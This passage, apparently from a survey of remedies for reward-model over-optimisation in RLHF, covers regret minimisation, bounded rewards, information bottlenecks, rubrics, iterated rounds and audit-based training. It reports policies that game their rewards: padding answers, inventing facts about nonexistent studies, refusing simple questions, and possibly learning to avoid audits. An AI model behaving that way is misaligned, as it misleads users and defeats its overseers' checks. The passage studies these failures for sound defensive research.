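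The team tested SignCert-PO on Reddit summaries and general instructions with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Judged by a gold model, it had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of AdvPO and uncertainty-weighted ensembles. It needs no extra reward models or training data. But it accounts for errors only in the reward model's last layer, because doing the same calculation for all the parameters took too much memory. If the features themselves cause the reward model to score a padded answer far above the rest, the radius can be large and the method will treat the score as reliable.

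Training can also be too pessimistic. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark from May 2026, maximising the worst-case reward did worse than plain PPO, while minimising the worst-case regret did better. The earlier example helps to explain why. Two responses score 1 and 0.9, and their true rewards may differ from these scores by 0.5 in total. In the worst case, the error lowers the reward of whichever response the policy gives more often, so maximising the worst-case reward leads to an even split. The split would still be even if the scores were 1 and 0.6, so the proxy's ranking has no effect on the policy.

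Minimising regret does use the ranking. Always giving the higher-scoring response risks a regret of 0.4, because the other response may be worth 1.4. The regret method's 60–40 split limits the regret to 0.24. With scores of 1 and 0.6, the method would give the higher-scoring response 90% of the time. The policy still hedges, but it hedges less when the scores are further apart.

### Bounded scores and constraints

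A survey by Wang and colleagues treats bounding and reshaping the reward as a separate class of remedy. A common way to bound a score r is to compare it with the score r₀ of a reference response to the same prompt:

bounded reward = 1 / (1 + exp(r₀ − r)).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the bounded reward is the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the new response to the reference response. Increasing the new response's lead from 0 to 2 points raises the bounded reward by 0.38, but increasing it from 6 to 8 points raises it by only 0.002. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 2,000 in the first case and by 1.04 in the second. With the raw scores as the reward, the factor would exceed 10¹⁷ in both cases. Bounding the reward therefore leaves little to gain from extreme scores, which are often errors.

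Bounding the reward does not change the ranking of responses to a prompt, so best-of-n would select the same response as before. Bounding helps only when training weighs reward against something else, such as the KL penalty or the reward on other prompts.

Many developers add together separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, tone and brevity. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied over-optimisation of such sums in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). Each score is a useful proxy only up to a threshold, and they found that these thresholds depend heavily on how the scores are correlated. A designer who measures each threshold separately may therefore set it in the wrong place.

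One method uses constrained reinforcement learning to stop each score from passing its threshold. Each score's weight is a separate multiplier that adjusts during training. GECO adjusts the balance between reconstruction and compression in a VAE the same way.

The thresholds are hard to find. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapted the method to a single reward model. To find its threshold, the researchers trained PPO policies without a KL penalty in several runs, plotted their gold scores, and chose the most cautious value. They then trained the policy to reach that reward while staying close to its starting point. A developer without a gold model would need human ratings at many points in each trial run. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a version that searches for the thresholds within a single run, but any such search needs some measure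 of real quality.

### An information bottleneck

*InfoRM* (2024) puts the compression term of a VAE into the reward model. An encoder turns each response into a distribution over codes, and the reward depends only on a code drawn from it. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as

log( 1 / (1 + exp(r(l) − r(w))) ) − β × [ KL(codes for w ‖ prior) + KL(codes for l ‖ prior) ].

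The first term is the usual reward-model objective. The second penalises the encoder for any information it keeps about the responses, and β now sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose encoding some feature takes half a nat for each response, and β is 0.1. With two responses per comparison, the feature adds 0.1 to the penalty for each comparison. Training discards the feature if it improves the average log-probability of the labels by only 0.02, but keeps it if the improvement is 0.2.

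The bottleneck should therefore remove incidental features that explain few of the labels. It should not remove length if labellers often favoured longer answers, because length then helps to predict their choices. Too large a β would cause posterior collapse in the reward model, and the score could then no longer distinguish responses. *InfoRM* also examines the codes in this compact space to detect over-optimisation. The method needs neither extra labels nor a second reward model, but the developer has to retrain the reward model.

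### Rubric-based rewards

A rubric replaces the overall score with a list of criteria, which a language model checks one by one. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the answer states the correct dose, names the main side effects and says when to see a doctor. If these carry weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and last earns a reward of 0.7. A developer can see why a response earned its reward and add a criterion when a new fault appears.

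A rubric is still a proxy, and the omitted-feature argument applies to it because qualities missing from the rubric add nothing to the reward. Experiments with narrower rewards show how a policy can exploit this. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries only for factual consistency with the source, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Ensembles helped little, probably because all the reward models gave this simple strategy high scores. Image models rewarded for including the requested objects likewise produced simpler scenes.

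Adding a criterion for specific details would penalise vague summaries, but it could reward invented details if the checker cannot verify them. Wang, Du and colleagues observed this problem with ordinary reward models. Neither of the two they tested in reinforcement learning could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The one built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The one built on Llama gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Policies trained on it left 67% to 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. A rubric that rewards detail or caution creates the same incentives unless its checker can verify the facts.

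### New comparisons in every round

To keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, developers can collect comparisons of the policy's current responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict the benefit. A single run that covers a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, gains d(α − β log d) in gold score. Suppose training covers the same distance in k rounds of d/k each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

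k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Splitting the distance over k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gain. With the earlier example values of α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, a distance of 4 gives a gain of 1.14 in one round, 1.97 in two and 2.80 in four, because each round stays on the early, steep part of the curve. The distances can add up because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Four rounds that each move 1 nat from their own starting point would end 16 nats from the original policy.

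The prediction cannot hold for every k, because βd log k grows without limit. If gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at a distance of 4 can gain more than √2 × 4, or about 5.7. The formula exceeds this bound at 44 rounds. Gao and colleagues expected their law to fail once the rounds became too short, but did not know how short that was.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and reward models of 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive in every version that restarted the policy from the supervised model. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, although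 the gap between proxy and gold scores never closed completely.

Most versions gained little after the third round. Shrinking gains fit the formula, under which the second, third and fourth rounds add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 times βd. But the experiment did not meet the formula's assumptions. The best version restarted from the supervised model each round, so its distances did not accumulate, and its growing data set should have changed β.

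Continuing from the latest policy is closer to what Gao and colleagues described, and it did worst. The policy over-optimised in the early rounds and did not recover. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Each round ran for 6,000 training steps, whereas the formula assumes that each stops early. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a blend of older and newer policy weights. This version improved steadily but did not catch up with the version that restarted.

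Part of the benefit of pooling comes from having more data. In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments with best-of-64, the share of the proxy gain not reflected in the gold score fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Fresh data helps too. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first-round models.

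### Audits by a stronger judge

A developer can have a more reliable judge check some responses during training, instead of retraining the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with policies and reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models supplied the gold score. Without these checks, 41% to 66% of the policies' proxy gain was not supported by the gold score, and the gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling.

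The audits check each response with probability p. An unaudited response earns its proxy score, while an audited one earns

gold score − F × max(0, proxy score − gold score − τ),

where τ is a tolerance and F sets the size of the fine. Suppose a padded answer has a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of 0.5, a plain answer scores 1 on both, and τ is 0.5. Without audits, the padded answer earns more. With p at 0.2 and F at 5, it earns −4.5 when audited and 0.7 on average, so the plain answer becomes the better choice.

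The researchers compared rare, severe audits with frequent, mild ones while keeping p × F at 1. They also tried targeted audits, which check a response when the main reward model scores it much higher than a reward model from another family does. Two judge models unrelated to the policies then compared the trained policies' responses with the starting policy's.

| Training | Responses audited | F | Win rate |
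|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |

Rare audits halved the share of unsupported proxy gain but hardly improved the responses. The researchers attribute this partly to the very large fines, which let a few responses dominate each update. Auditing more responses also brings more of the gold score into training, but audits without fines produced only a small gain, which suggests that the fines account for most of the improvement.

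Targeted audits had the highest win rate, but each audit raised it by about as much as a random one, roughly 0.3 percentage points per thousand audits. The number of targeted audits was also harder to plan for. The researchers set the threshold to audit 5% of responses, but the share rose to 8.2% as the policy changed. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which may mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits. The evidence is weak because the difference from random audits was within the margin of error.

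A developer who could use the stronger judge for every response would not need the reward model. Audits make sense when the judge is expensive, as people are. But each training run produced about 307,000 responses, so the targeted audits required about 25,000 judgements and the frequent random ones about 61,000, which is as many as some entire preference data sets contain.

### What the remedies cost and who judged them

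| Remedy | Extra models | Extra labels | Judge in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble (Coste and colleagues) | Four more reward models, all used throughout policy training | None | Gold model |
| Ensemble (Eisenstein and colleagues) | The same, plus separate pretraining for the best version | None | A larger reward model and a prompted language model |
| Weight averaging | Several reward models in training, one afterwards | None | The language model that supplied the labels |
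| Advantage-sign weighting | None | None | Gold model |
| Regret minimisation | None | None | Gold model |
| Repeated rounds | A new reward model each round | New comparisons each round | Gold model |
| Audits | A stronger judge, plus a second reward model for targeting | Judgements of 2% to 20% of responses | Two unrelated language models |

None of these tests used people as the final judges, and the choice of automatic judge can affect the result. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies with two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles detected less reward hacking than a language model not trained on them.

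Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons. But human mistakes can be systematic, as when evaluators accept persuasive wrong answers, and reward models trained on such labels will all tend to score those answers highly.
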